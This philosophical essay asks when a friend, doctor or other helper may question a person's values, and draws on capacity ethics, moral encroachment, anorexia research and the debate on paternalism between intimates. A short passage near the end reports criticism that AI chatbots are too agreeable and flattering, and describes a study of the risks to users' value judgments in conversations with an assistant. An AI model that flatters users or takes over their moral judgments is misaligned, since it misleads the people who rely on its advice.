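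Some philosophers would reject such weighing, at least when the helper wants to override a value. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) counts Mill and the philosopher Joel Feinberg among them. If Jane's friend used the formula to decide whether to delete her manuscript, a large enough *B* would always justify deleting it. Mill would reply that her right to decide should not be weighed against the benefits, though he could accept using the formula to decide whether to question her values. Ryan Davis might object even to questioning if Jane had asked her friend never to raise the subject.

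### Riskier decisions and the ability to decide

Doctors face a related problem when they have to judge whether a patient has the capacity to refuse treatment. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the riskier a choice is, the more decision-making ability a patient needs to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* illustrates this with a patient who refuses a safe and highly effective treatment and will die without it. Wrongly refusing would be much worse for this patient than wrongly consenting. On Buchanan and Brock's view, doctors may therefore set a higher standard for refusing, and a patient could have the capacity to accept the treatment but not to refuse it.

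If the threshold rises with the stakes, high stakes make it easier to doubt a patient's capacity, because someone who reasons fairly well may still fall short of the higher standard. Buchanan and Brock justify this by saying that assessments of capacity exist to balance freedom of choice against welfare. If only freedom mattered, doctors would honour any choice a patient could express. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* also holds that more serious consequences call for more capacity. It reports that this is why Paul Appelbaum's group, whose account of capacity lies behind the MacArthur test, avoided setting a pass mark.

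The ethicist Mark Wicclair objects that a patient cannot be competent to say yes to a treatment and incompetent to say no to it. To make either choice sensibly, she has to understand what will happen with and without the treatment. Den Hartogh thinks Wicclair is basically right, because a person with the authority to make a decision has it whichever way she decides. If a doctor concludes that a patient is not competent to refuse an operation, her consent would not have been valid either, so the doctor would still need a representative's agreement if she changed her mind.

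But den Hartogh argues that this objection does not defeat part of Buchanan and Brock's idea. A doctor could still require more ability when one of the options is very dangerous, as long as the same standard applies to accepting and refusing. In practice, doctors usually investigate only refusals, since they presume that patients are competent until they have a reason to doubt it. He accepts this practice because he considers the alternative, examining everyone, far more paternalistic.

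It is still unclear why danger should affect how much ability a person needs. Ian Wilks, who defends the higher standard, compares the patient to an acrobat of middling skill, who might be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker reply that the net may make the acrobat safer, but not more competent. They also point out that risky decisions are not always difficult. People can find it easy to choose when their lives are at stake, and can struggle to choose between two harmless options. *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker, 2022) repeats their claim that a standard that rises with risk is "a nonsense".

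The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a better example for separating a person's ability from what is at stake. A cooking student makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is no worse at omelettes on the day when a bad one would lose her a place at chef school, but it might still be reasonable to want better odds before she risks the place. The reason for requiring more ability would be to protect her, not that she had been judged a worse cook.

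Similarly, if Jane risks her savings on a novel, her friend has more reason to worry about her, but no more reason to think she reasons badly. He should be able to tell her the plan frightens him without implying that she is unfit to make it.

### Raising the standard or improving the evidence

Many critics of a rising standard still think risk matters. They say the ability a patient needs stays the same, but doctors should check more carefully whether she has it when more depends on the answer. Douglas (2022) allows for this view in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* by distinguishing the true standard of competence, which is the ability a person needs to decide autonomously, from the test doctors use to detect that ability. Nobody chooses the true standard, but doctors have to choose how demanding to make the test. A harder test wrongly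 passes fewer patients but wrongly fails more.

Douglas argues for a harder test of competence when a patient refuses treatment than when she accepts it. Doctors are supposed to offer only treatments that are good for the patient, and usually do. If a patient who cannot decide for herself accepts such a treatment, she will probably still get what is best for her. If she refuses and the doctor wrongly treats her refusal as competent, she will probably lose something she needs.

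Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, go further and defend a standard that itself rises with risk. They argue that it is coherent, avoids paternalism and is the best way to judge capacity accurately. Part of their argument is about how often doctors would make each kind of mistake. They imagine scoring patients' abilities from 0 to 100, with a middle zone where it is uncertain who has capacity. A fixed standard has to be neutral about risk, so it sits at the midpoint of that zone. A variable standard is below the midpoint for safe decisions and above it for dangerous ones.

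The variable standard wrongly disqualifies more patients than the fixed standard when decisions are dangerous, and fewer when they are safe. Since safe decisions are much more common, Kim and Berens conclude that the fixed standard wrongly takes the decision away from more people overall, while the variable standard more often leaves it with people who cannot make it. This is a good answer to the view that a variable standard must be more paternalistic, but counting mistakes does not show how bad each one is. The patients whom the variable standard wrongly disqualifies may have to undergo major surgery they refused, while many of those it spares would only have lost the choice between two ointments.

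Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, similarly objects that Douglas counts the harm of leaving a vulnerable patient untreated but overlooks the harm of ignoring a refusal from a patient who was able to decide. Pugh thinks this second harm also grows with the seriousness of the decision, because serious decisions do more to determine whether a person lives by her own values. In the formula, Douglas raises *B* but not *C*, and Pugh points out that *C* may rise too. If both rise in proportion, the threshold should stay the same.

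Pugh himself proposes keeping the standard fixed and requiring better evidence when the decision is riskier. A harder test reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas better evidence can reduce both. He adapts an example from the official guidance on mental capacity law in England and Wales. Elliot has agreed, after long discussion with his daughter, to move into a care home. He is now in hospital with a broken leg after a fall, and says he does not want to go back to the home. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he is not depressed, which would stop the nurses from wrongly dismissing his wishes. His daughter might say that he is contradicting everything he has told her for months, which would be a reason to talk to him further before accepting what he says.

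Checking everyone so thoroughly would be a mistake. Careful assessments take up staff time and appointments, and patients can find it distressing to have their judgment examined. Pugh adds that the examination may make them trust themselves less, which would damage the autonomy doctors want to respect. These burdens are easier to justify when a mistake in either direction would be serious.

Wilks thinks that checking less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, just as a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for passing. Pugh replies that an easy exam lets more students pass without changing what it takes to have learnt the subject. Passing a student who hasn't learnt it is a mistake, and a teacher who forgot this would have no reason to improve the exam.

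*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* also treats the role of risk as a matter of evidence. It relies on the presumption that patients have capacity and on a reasonable-person standard, and does not suppose that anyone could be capable of accepting a treatment but not of refusing it.

Doctors are divided. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, interviewed 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand who regularly assess capacity in general hospitals. Several said they raise the standard as the risk increases, while others said they look for more evidence. Some worried that a patient with a cognitive impairment who made a risky choice would have to prove her capacity, even though the law presumes it. Most agreed that a riskier decision calls for a more thorough assessment and more effort to support the patient.

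One of their cases shows how much the choice of approach can matter. A woman with anorexia also had trouble swallowing, and an assessor judged that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity. The lower risk was an important part of the new judgment, though the staff had also made her mealtimes more flexible. If Pugh is right, the lower risk could justify a less searching assessment, but it could not by itself make her more able to decide.

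One psychiatrist told Kane and colleagues that life-or-death consequences easily alarm people, and that the alarm clouds their judgment. Friends are probably at least as prone to this, and they have no colleague to ask for a second opinion.

Pugh's proposal is useful to Jane's friend when *B* and *C* are both large, meaning he has much to gain and much to lose by speaking. The formula then gives him no reason to move the threshold, but he has good reason to make sure which side of it he is on. He could read her latest manuscript properly, or see whether her low mood lasts beyond the next rejection. But if he interviews her sister, her doctor and two former colleagues, Jane may be more hurt by the investigation than by the question. And if she has stopped taking her heart medicine, he should ask her about that today, which he can do without mentioning the novels.

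### Moral stakes and thinking badly of someone

In the debate about capacity, high stakes usually make it easier to justify doubting a person. Some philosophers of knowledge argue that moral stakes can make it harder. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a man who has struggled with alcohol and has been sober for eight months. He resists the wine at a reception and comes home proud of himself. But the guest speaker spilled a drink on the man's sleeve, and when his wife smells it, she concludes that he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder think she wrongs him by believing this, even if she says nothing.

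It seems odd that she could wrong him by following her evidence. Basu and Schroeder answer that her evidence was not good enough, because a belief that would wrong someone needs more support than a harmless one. Philosophers call this idea *moral encroachment*. The smell of wine might be enough to conclude that a stranger had been drinking, but not that her husband had broken his promise.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) defends a related view in "The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations". Suppose most of the Black people at a private club are staff, and a guest therefore assumes that a Black man near the door is an attendant, when he is a member. Bolinger thinks the guest may have been right to consider this probable, but should not have taken it for granted, given the moral stakes of being wrong. Jane's friend might similarly reason that Jane has no talent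 because hardly anyone still unpublished at sixty does. His assumption does not carry the history that makes the guest's so insulting, but he would be ignoring everything he could learn from Jane's own books, and she would have reason to resent that.

Critics doubt that morality changes how much evidence a belief needs. In "Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment", Georgi Gardiner (2018) argues that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with the beliefs in these examples. The wife smells alcohol, but her husband has been sober for eight months, and people often spill drinks at receptions. If she jumps to the conclusion that he has been drinking, she reasons badly, and we can say so without appealing to the moral stakes. This explanation works less well when the evidence is strong and the belief is still false. But it is also less clear in that case that she has wronged him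 rather than been unlucky.

James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson (2021) raise a different difficulty in "Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment". Most defenders of moral encroachment say that moral stakes affect what a person may believe outright, but not how probable she should think it. Fritz and Jackson argue that the main arguments for the first claim support the second equally well. This would cause trouble for the threshold formula, because a helper would count the insult of a false suspicion twice if it both lowered *p* and raised *C*.

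It seems better to count the insult only in *C*. The wife can then use everything she knows about her husband to judge how likely it is that he has been drinking, and separately consider how much it would hurt him to be asked. She does not have to believe he has been drinking before she says anything. When *B* is 40 and *C* is 5, a helper should ask even if he thinks nothing is wrong, as long as the chance that something is wrong is above 11%.

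How much a question hurts depends a lot on how the helper asks it. If the wife asks her husband "Have you been drinking?", she shows nearly as much suspicion as if she had accused him. If she just says that his sleeve smells of wine, he can tell her about the speaker, and perhaps about how pleased he is with himself.

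## Whether the threshold should rise when a value is part of the person's identity

Some questions hurt however tactfully a helper asks them, because they concern something the person regards as part of who they are. Jane would think she had made a mistake if her friend convinced her that she had bought the wrong car, but if he convinced her that she should never have written novels, she might wonder who she had been for the past forty years.

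A value's *centrality* is the degree to which the person sees it as part of who they are. Intuitively, a helper should need stronger grounds to question a more central value. But central values also shape more of a person's life, so a bad one can do more damage.

### Ground projects

Most desires depend on the assumption that the person will go on living. Jane wants a working boiler next winter because she expects to be alive then, but this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams calls a desire categorical if it does not depend on this assumption, and so can itself give a person a reason to live. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* sets out his idea of a *ground project*, a categorical desire that is closely tied to a person's existence, gives their life meaning and motivates them to go on living. Such a project may conflict radically with morality, but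 it can also be altruistic and even require self-sacrifice.

If Jane's friend wrongly talks her out of a preference for one brand of coffee, she loses a small pleasure that she can easily replace, but if he wrongly talks her out of a ground project, she may lose what made her other plans worth making. Williams thought that some people who lost such a project might feel that they might as well have died, though he did not think that everyone would want to die. He also thought that most people have several connected projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost most of them. So her friend should consider what else she has, and he can take more risks in questioning her novel if she also runs a choir and looks after her grandchildren than if the novel is her only reason to get out of bed.

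A person who gives up a central value may also lose others. Levine's *the self is moral* describes a person's ideas as a network in which the most central ones cannot change without changing many others. If Jane stopped believing in her writing, she might also lose interest in her writers' group, her reading and the house by the sea that she bought for the quiet. Tiberius suggests that it can make sense to discount a value so dysfunctional that it has no connections to other values and rewards, but this will rarely be true of a central value.

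A question might do Jane some harm even if she rejects the doubt behind it. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces, Williams remarks that one good sign that a person's existence has a point is "that the question of its point does not arise". A friend who asks Jane what her life as a writer has been for raises that question. But this is a weak argument for silence, because the question may also never arise for a contented cult member.

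### What a person cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt gives a different reason for caution. *The importance of what we care about* (Frankfurt, 1982) uses Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other, as its main example of what Frankfurt calls *volitional necessity*. Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to and did not wish that he could. According to a review of the collection named after the essay, people in this position do not usually feel that something has overcome their will, and they may even find the compulsion liberating.

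If Jane cares about writing in this way, arguments against it will probably fail. They also need to start from something she already cares about. *The Reasons of Love*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Frankfurt, reports his view that people cannot find reasons to care about anything unless they already care about something. Her friend can appeal to her love of her children to question how much she writes. But if she cares most about writing, he may have little else to appeal to, and if he succeeded, she would have little left to give her reasons to care about other things.

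Frankfurt thinks people need such limits because their decisions would otherwise be arbitrary, but *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that people can form autonomous cares without first discovering what they are unable to give up. If so, Jane may have more freedom than she thinks when she says she could never stop writing. Her friend doesn't need to settle this dispute, but he should remember that people say "I can't stop" sometimes out of devotion and sometimes out of habit. Even if she cannot stop and does not want to, writing may still be bad for her.

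### When people identify with what harms them

The same facts also support a case against extra caution. A central value affects a person's friendships, money and plans, so it does the most damage when it is poorly held. In the threshold formula, centrality can raise *B* as well as *C*. An occasional bettor may lose a few evenings and some cash, while a man who thinks of himself as a gambler may choose his friends, job and city to suit the habit. If helpers always needed stronger grounds to question central values, they would be slower to speak to the gambler, who needs help more.

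People with anorexia can identify with an illness that may kill them. The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) describes interviews by Tony Hope, Jacinta Tan and their colleagues with 29 women being treated at clinics in southern England. The researchers did not ask about authenticity or identity, but almost all the women spoke of an authentic self and considered its relation to the illness important. Many saw anorexia as separate from their real selves. Some described a struggle between the two, and some said other people could help the real self grow stronger.

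Like J, the swimmer, a woman who feels this struggle may already agree with the helper but not say so at the time. Hope's group therefore think that doctors should not simply accept a refusal of help, although they deny that the distinction between a real and an unreal self can justify overriding a refusal. They suggest following the patient's views over time. They think persistent conflict may indicate that she lacks decision-making capacity, and that this might be enough to justify overriding her refusal. A later paper from these interviews, *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013), argues that conflict between anxiety and the evidence makes patients' preferences unstable, and that this instability leads to their doubts about who they are.

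Some people with anorexia regard it as part of who they are. Rosie, a participant, says "it was all of me" in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, a study of young people's recovery. Five of the ten women in *How and why does the disease progress?* identified with the illness. Three of those five formed a new identity as they recovered, and one participant described having to grieve for a part of herself. *Externalizing your eating disorder* reports that people's views ranged from seeing anorexia as themselves to seeing it as alien, and that a person's view could change during the illness.

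Helpers can also contribute to an identity. In *Being and doing anorexia nervosa*, O'Connell (2021) describes coming to value an identity based on her diagnosis while she was in hospital. She began to prize medical signs of poor health, and thinks this helped to prolong her self-starvation. She later interviewed 13 other people with the diagnosis for *Making Meaning(s) of a Diagnosis* (O'Connell, 2026), and found that they had learned to identify with anorexia partly through treatment. These are small studies of one illness, but they suggest that a helper should not assume a value's place in someone's identity is fixed. For example, if Jane's friend has introduced her for thirty years as "my friend the novelist", he has made it a little harder for her to be anything else.

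### Whether later gratitude justifies earlier doubt

Tan and colleagues asked the same group, aged 15 to 26, about compulsory treatment. Only two had received it under mental health law, but 15 described some loss of choice, such as a doctor's threat to use the law or a parent's consent on their behalf. All 29 thought doctors should impose treatment on people with anorexia when this was necessary to save their lives. Many had resisted treatment and were grateful for it afterwards. One said that without treatment she would have starved herself to death and missed the happy future she now expected.

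They were much less willing to approve of compulsion when the patient's life was not in danger. Two thought it could be useful early in the illness, but most thought recovery needed some cooperation from the patient. They most resented feeling dismissed, belittled or punished by staff or parents. Some who had lost a lot of freedom did not mind, because they trusted the people who had taken it away.

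A helper might seem justified in doubting a person's central value if that person will one day be grateful. Bergamin, Luigjes and colleagues (2022) give this view some support in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*. They argue that nobody can tell whether a motive is authentic by looking at a single moment, and they describe a patient who is fully committed to staying thin when she enters hospital but no longer fully endorses that aim after gaining weight.

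But the later view is not always the better one. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. If she broke her promise, the middle-aged landowner would no doubt be grateful, but his gratitude would be little evidence that she had been right to doubt the young man's ideals.

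Gratitude is also poor evidence when the interference produced it. A cult can persuade a recruit to be thankful that it took him from his family. The patients' gratitude is better evidence, partly because many of them recall wanting help even while they resisted it. One said that people with a mental illness have lucid moments when they crave help. If a person already wanted help, her later thanks fit something she cared about before anyone changed her mind. But the interviews can't show how often gratitude follows treatment, because patients who had died couldn't take part and those still angry about their treatment may have been less willing to.

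Gratitude also comes too late to help the helper decide. It may remove the person's complaint against him, but it can't turn a lucky guess into a well-founded doubt. Evidence that many people with a similar value have later disowned it can help him beforehand. A friend of someone with anorexia has some such evidence. Jane's friend has none, unless he knows many former novelists. But since he only wants to ask her a question, he can find out fairly soon whether she thinks it was worth asking.

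### Which changes make someone seem a different person

To be careful with central values, a helper has to know which ones they are. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which changes people think most affect a person's identity. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after an accident, and rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

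In another experiment, 209 people judged how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes affected the friend's true self. Both groups answered on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| What changes | After the pill | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
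| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memories | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this research and records it as successful. That attempt, Feldman and Wong's *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (2025), also compared morality with ideology and religion.

In the pill experiment, the item closest to Jane's writing was wanting to be a doctor, which scored only 35.5. So most people would probably think Jane was still very much Jane without her novels. But Strohminger and Nichols asked about other people, and they point out that desires may define us more to ourselves than to others. Jane's friend may care most about her kindness and her jokes, and not notice how much of herself Jane would lose if she stopped writing. The scores also measure how different a person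 would seem, not how much that person has to live for, so a ground project could score low.

The same experiment is little help with Joe, the gay evangelical. People thought that a pill that removed someone's religious piety would change that person by 52.1%, and that a pill that removed someone's homosexuality would change that person by 58.1%. Opinions varied widely about both.

Helpers may also underestimate how much the changes they want would alter a person's identity. Heiphetz et al. (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which adults thought that fictional characters' identities changed more when the characters changed for the worse than for the better. A friend who is sure that Jane would be better off as a potter may therefore think the change is minor, when to Jane it would be enormous.

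### How people respond when someone challenges a central value

Central values may also be harder to shift. Bardi and Goodwin argue in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that people tend to forget events that conflict with such values, or reinterpret them to fit. If a challenge is very threatening, people may reject it without thinking about it, as an extremely devout person might reject an attack on tradition. Bardi and Goodwin therefore doubt that direct persuasion causes most changes in values. They think lasting change usually takes repeated challenges in the same direction, although one long discussion can sometimes be enough.

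Some psychologists and political scientists once feared that challenging a view would strengthen it. In a 2010 paper, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for this *backfire effect* in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested 52 issues, many of them highly partisan, and found no correction that backfired. Nyhan and Porter also found none in their fact-checking experiments during the 2016 campaign.

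So Jane's friend need not worry that telling her an unwelcome fact will make her beliefs about it less accurate. These experiments tested factual beliefs, so their failure to find backfire effects is less reassuring about values. A helper who attacks a central value will probably meet resistance, but there is no good evidence that the attack will strengthen the person's commitment to it.

The kind of argument he uses may matter too. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Andrew Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty found that the more people based an attitude on moral concerns, the better moral arguments against it worked compared with practical ones. Practical arguments worked better on people whose attitudes had little to do with morality. By analogy, a friend who tells Dahlia that sleep would help her climate work may be more likely to persuade her than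 one who warns her about her pension.

### Questioning the interpretation before the value

This suggests a middle position, in which a value's importance to someone's identity affects what a helper should question first more than whether he should speak. He can begin with how the person interprets the value or lives by it, and question the value itself only if that is not enough. Bergamin and colleagues describe a perfectionist who thinks her high standards are an important part of a fulfilling life but struggles to keep a job because of them. If she relaxed them a little at work, she might get on better with her colleagues and have more careers open to her. A friend could suggest this without asking her to become a different sort of person.

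People often identify with the specific form that a value takes, so a helper who accepts Jane's creativity but questions her novels may still be questioning her identity. Jane may never have called herself creative, but she writes "novelist" on every form that asks for her occupation. If she took up pottery instead, she would still be creative but would lose that identity. Bergamin and colleagues make a similar point about a woman who dreams of becoming a doctor in a society that expects her to be a housewife. She might find new purpose in caring for her family, but another woman who made the same change might feel depressed and empty.

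So her friend should begin with whatever she could change and still feel like herself, whether it is general or specific. He could ask whether a publisher's rejection has to mean that a book has failed, or whether she would enjoy writing something shorter between novels. Either change would leave her a novelist, and two weak manuscripts and a miserable winter are enough reason to suggest it. He would need stronger evidence that writing is making her life worse before asking whether she should be a novelist at all, and he should probably check first that she is willing to talk about it. He should also have some idea of what she would live for if she decided to stop.

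This order doesn't help when the person can't safely live by the value in any form. E would rather die than give up being thin, and she would not accept a milder version of the ideal. Her friend has to question the value itself. Because she may die within a year, he has no reason to delay just because she identifies with it. He can still look for something else that she cares about. Two of the women Tan and colleagues interviewed accepted treatment because their illness distressed their parents, not because they wanted to recover.

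Jane's heart medicine is urgent too, but her friend can insist that she buy it without criticizing her for being a novelist. If he eventually asks her about being a novelist, she may say that she would rather be a failed novelist than a successful potter. He should then ask what she means. If she means that she is too old to become anyone else, he can gently disagree. But if she has thought about the other lives she could have had and still prefers this one, he should not raise the question again unless he learns that the writing is doing her serious new harm.

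## Whether closeness to the person lowers the threshold

Suppose Jane's friend of thirty years and her dentist both suspect, on the same evidence, that writing is making her miserable. The friend can ask her about it over dinner. If the dentist asks, she will probably wonder what business it is of his. The stakes are the same, and writing is just as central to who she is, so the difference must lie in her relationship with each of them. What matters may be closeness itself or something that usually comes with it, such as trust, which some friends lack and some professionals have.

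### Trust, intimacy, skill and intertwined lives

Besides her conditions about harm, the prospects of change and the helper's knowledge, Tiberius requires a suitable relationship before a helper overrides a person's values. Two of the four variables she uses to describe this relationship are trust and intimacy. Trust is the person's confidence that the helper has their best interests at heart. It lets the helper be more honest about what might be wrong with the person's life, and makes the person more likely to accept help. Intimacy is how well the two know and understand each other, and without it advice about how to live can seem nosy or condescending. Changing a value is hard, so people want some reason to think the change will be good for them before they try, and advice from someone who knows them well and cares about them provides one.

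Skill in communicating matters because some ways of telling a person that her goals are bad for her are easier to bear than others. How much the two people share their lives also matters. A spouse can criticise more freely than most friends, since the couple have to live together and share each other's burdens.

None of these is enough by itself. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither can assume that the other still wishes them well. Many parents care about their children's welfare more than anything, yet still see them as the children they once were. A friend may have both trust and understanding but be too tactless for anyone to take in what he says. Tiberius thinks that mutual dependence can make up for some of these failings, because both people may suffer greatly if things stay as they are, but dependence guarantees nothing if the other qualities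 are missing. She doesn't specify how much of each quality a helper needs, and a formal role can change the amounts. A therapist, for example, can manage with less intimate knowledge of a patient, partly because she knows more about people in general.

Intimacy mainly improves a helper's judgment of how likely it is that a value is bad for the person. This helps him see whether he has reached the threshold for questioning it, but does little to lower that threshold. Trust and skill can lower it. A person who trusts the helper will probably gain more from a justified question and suffer less from a mistaken one.

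### What Liam's therapist, mother and friends can say

Tiberius thinks Liam's therapist can be blunt about his controlling fiancé because she knows his situation and has experience finding out how people can change. He has also presumably gone to her to talk about his life, so she is not intruding. She can be blunt without telling him to call off the wedding, for example by pointing out that he has spent four sessions working out how to avoid upsetting his fiancé and asking whether he expects this to stop after they marry.

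Liam's mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he will probably hear whatever she says about his fiancé as an objection to his marrying any man, and he may defend his fiancé more firmly as a result. Tiberius advises her to say nothing. That seems right when it comes to the fiancé, though she could still tell Liam that he is always welcome at home. The trouble comes from her past behaviour, so a mother who had been kind to his previous boyfriends could ask him much more. Liam's mother should still speak up if she sees the fiancé hit him.

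His friends are somewhere in between. Tiberius, who counts herself among them, says they need to be careful but might find ways to talk to him about how the relationship affects his ability to get what matters to him. If he has stopped playing in a band since the engagement, the drummer could say she misses him and ask whether he misses the band. He may tell her he was bored with it anyway. If he says his fiancé doesn't like him going out, she can ask how he feels about that.

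Under the threshold formula, the same doubt can justify one of these people in speaking but not another. Suppose the drummer and the mother both think there is an even chance that the marriage would be bad for Liam. He trusts the drummer, so the benefit of a justified question from her might be 12 and the harm of a mistaken one 3, which gives a threshold of 0.2. He would hardly listen to his mother and would be badly hurt, so her figures might be 2 and 8, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the drummer should ask and the mother should not, although neither has better evidence.

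Liam might also ask an AI assistant about his fiancé. Tiberius compares chatbots with friends in her book *Artificially Yours* (2026). In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she says that chatbots can give helpful advice but cannot be ideal friends, because they cannot currently care about anyone. She also finds them too agreeable and flattering. According to *Artificially yours…*, Open Forum's review of the book, she thinks friction with difficult friends is part of the value of friendship.

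Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They rated the risk to a user's value judgments as absent when Claude helped the user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives, and as severe when the user systematically handed over moral judgments. Anthropic reports severe risk in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild risk in about 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgments, but they could have detected it only if users had revealed it in the same conversation. Helping Liam work out how he wants a husband to treat him would probably be safer than giving him a verdict on his fiancé.

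### Tsai's case for intimates

Some philosophers think closeness justifies much more than a question. Tsai argues in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* (2018) that it can make interference acceptable. His examples include a friend who hides someone's cigarettes, a wife who swaps the cardigan in her husband's suitcase for a blazer before his job interview, and a woman who doesn't tell her roommate that an abusive ex-boyfriend came by. Tsai thinks such an act may be wrong for an acquaintance but unobjectionable for an intimate.

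He thinks a close relationship can weaken both of his earlier objections to paternalism, which are that the helper distrusts the other person and intrudes on their decisions.

He explains this partly by shared history. Close friends have usually been guiding and helping each other for years, and have come to expect it. Each may ask personal questions or phone late at night, and over time they come to an understanding about how far they may intrude. Two people who are raising children or renovating a house together also have reasons to interfere with each other that outsiders do not have, because the project belongs to both of them.

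Tsai also appeals to mutual vulnerability. Friends show each other fears and weaknesses that they hide from other people. If one of them later acts on the belief that the other can't manage a situation alone, he is relying on what she chose to reveal, so she is less likely to find it insulting. So the same question about a person's health may be creepy from an acquaintance but comforting from a friend.

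Tsai denies that friends' superior knowledge fully explains this, since a stranger could in principle know just as much. He also denies that people consent to interference when they become friends. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Owens, in which two colleagues who take the same bus home gradually become friends through conversation and small favours. Neither sets out to make a friend, so it would be odd to say that they agreed to interference.

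Tsai accepts that there are limits. Young adults may feel that their parents' loving help threatens their independence, and people who enjoy being cared for may still dislike looking as though they need it. Help can also make two people less equal, because one has done something the other could not do alone. This matters less if they take turns helping each other. If Liam persuaded the drummer to leave a bad job last year, he has less reason to feel that she is talking down to him now.

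### Bengtson and Midtgaard's reply

In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the claim that closeness always makes paternalism less wrong, as well as the weaker claim that it generally does. They leave open whether paternalism between intimates is just as wrong as it is elsewhere or worse.

Bengtson and Midtgaard begin with beneficence, the idea that people have stronger reasons to promote the good of those they are close to. The philosopher David Enoch remarks that it would be much more objectionable for a distant colleague to hide his candy than for his wife to do it. They reply that therapists and paramedics also have especially strong reasons to protect people, so such reasons are not unique to close relationships. That is true, but a wife may still have more reason to help than a colleague has.

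Bengtson and Midtgaard's other replies are stronger. A duty to help someone does not show that paternalism is a permissible way to do it. A wife may also have a stronger duty than a colleague to respect her husband's choices, which could cancel out her stronger duty to help him. They suggest that people would be more annoyed if their partner signed them up for a gym than if their doctor did.

On shared projects, Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine a couple raising children. The father drinks too much, and the mother doesn't pass on an invitation from his drinking companions. If she does this only so that the children are better looked after, she isn't being paternalistic, because she isn't acting for his good. To test whether a shared project matters when the helper is acting for the man's good, they describe a man whose drinking interferes with his work clearing plastic from turtles' habitats.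 In one version, his partner shares the project and withholds the invitation for his own sake. In the other, an acquaintance who has no part in the project, but knows just as much about his interests, withholds it for the same reason. Bengtson and Midtgaard find the two acts equally objectionable. This seems right, since sharing the turtle project has little to do with whether his partner may withhold an invitation for his own good.

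Bengtson and Midtgaard take the argument from knowledge more seriously. People who are close usually know more about each other's plans and moods, so they are more likely to do some good, and Bengtson and Midtgaard accept that this affects whether interference is permissible. But a therapist may know a patient better than the patient's friends do, and a stranger with a very good algorithm might know more still. They also cite experiments in which people choosing for someone else were less inclined to give losses more weight than gains, and suggest that some distance may improve judgment in a similar way. People who are close may also need more evidence than strangers before they interfere, because they could damage a valuable relationship between equals and because friends should be slower to think badly of each other.

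Bengtson and Midtgaard suggest that so many people still excuse paternalism between intimates because they confuse it with other things. People may assume that a husband has agreed to let his wife hide the candy, in which case she is hardly being paternalistic. They may also be thinking of interference on behalf of a joint project, or of convenience. In a village where certain people are likely to drink too much, it may be efficient to make their partners responsible for stopping them, so that everyone knows whose job it is.

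The point about consent is plausible, because many couples make such agreements. But Tsai could reply that a couple may know how far each may go without having agreed to it. After twenty years, a wife may know that her husband will laugh when he finds the blazer in his suitcase. If such an understanding can partly take the place of consent, their history matters after all. It would not help a wife whose husband has always hated people touching his luggage, however close they are, so Bengtson and Midtgaard would still be right that closeness gives no general licence.

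### From interfering to questioning

Bengtson and Midtgaard define paternalism as interference that bypasses a person's judgment for that person's own good. A helper who asks a question or gives a reason normally appeals to the person's judgment, so most of their argument does not apply directly to the helper.

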